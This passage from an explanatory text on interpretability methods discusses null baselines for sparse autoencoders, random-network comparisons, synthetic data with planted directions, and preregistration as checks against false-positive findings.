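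Each baseline also disables only part of the autoencoder, so it is a proper null only for measures that depend on that part. Probing uses the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. The frozen-decoder baseline still has a trained encoder, so its good probing score isn't very surprising. The frozen encoder is a better null for probing, and it achieves about 62% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. This is partly because the researchers pick the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and with that many random directions, some will line up with the concept by luck. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

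The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point. This leaves a lot of room for learning, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64. Partial alignment therefore can't explain most of the result, and their main point, that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of a meaningful dictionary, still holds. They describe this as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

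### Whether a random network is the right comparison

Even a random network has an architecture, keeps words distinct, and mixes information from different positions in a regular way. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on such a network might be accurately capturing this simple computation. If so, some of the reports from random networks in the worked example are true positives, and 60% is the wrong number to use in the formula.

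Whether it is wrong depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a layer's activations distinguish positive from negative reviews, finding the same in a random network doesn't contradict her. If she claims that training taught the network about sentiment, she needs the 60% figure. The objection is a good reason to state the claim precisely, but not a defense of the stronger claim.

A researcher can also use nulls that remove less. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, and each suits a different question.

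| Null | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Keep the word vectors and randomise the layers | Was the information already in the word vectors? |
| Randomise one block of layers | Does this block contribute? |
| Shuffle the labels | Could the method have fitted anything? |
| Use an early checkpoint from training | Had the network learned this by then? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Does the finding depend on particular units? |

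Many of these nulls take little compute, since they need no retraining and sometimes only one pass through the network. But when there are several, a researcher can pick the easiest one to beat. In Heap and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, copies with random weights matched in scale to the trained ones behaved more like the trained model than the model with its actual initial weights did. A researcher who compared her results only with the initial weights might credit training with a difference that came from the size of the weights.

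Estimating the false-positive rate in the example requires an ordinary, competent model that lacks the concept, and none of these networks is one. Tests on a random network can't measure how often a method confuses one learned concept with another that usually accompanies it.

### Planting the answer

Another option is to build data in which the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

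When all directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By this measure, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

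Tests on random networks can't reveal this kind of failure, because they only measure how often a method reports something that isn't there. Tests with planted answers also measure how much the method misses, and they have shown that explained variance is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right dictionary.

Planted data is limited because someone has to choose what to plant. These activations were sums of directions that occur independently, as the autoencoder's prior assumes. Because these conditions favour the autoencoder, its failures are informative, but a success might not carry over to a real network, and TopK's advantage seems not to have. On Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as frozen versions of other designs came to theirs, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's earlier success to the simplified setup.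 However, TopK also recovered directions best on a separate benchmark whose features are correlated.

Researchers can train a network on a task they fully understand without knowing which mechanism it will learn. Teams studying networks that multiply permutations knew the mathematics completely but still disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned.

### Deciding before looking

In all these checks, the researcher chooses the layers, prompts, nulls and thresholds. If she runs independent tests on ten layers at the 5% level and reports the best result, she has about a 40% chance of reporting a significant effect even when none exists. Preregistration, which psychologists adopted widely after the replication crisis, means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. Readers can then tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards. In interpretability,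 a researcher could register the three parts of the task, the prior, the null, and the result that would count against the claim.

Registering a prediction need not prevent researchers from changing their minds. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the board in the Othello network only after they had relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours". A researcher who made a similar discovery today could register the new labels and test them on a network that nobody had examined yet. Exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, doesn't need a registered prediction. Sarma and Kay registered their survey as exploratory and ask readers to interpret the findings qualitatively.

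Preregistration can't fix a bad measurement. A researcher could register the method from the worked example, follow her plan exactly, and still get a positive result from 60% of random networks. She also wouldn't learn whether a second, incompatible circuit fits the data equally well unless her plan included a search for one.
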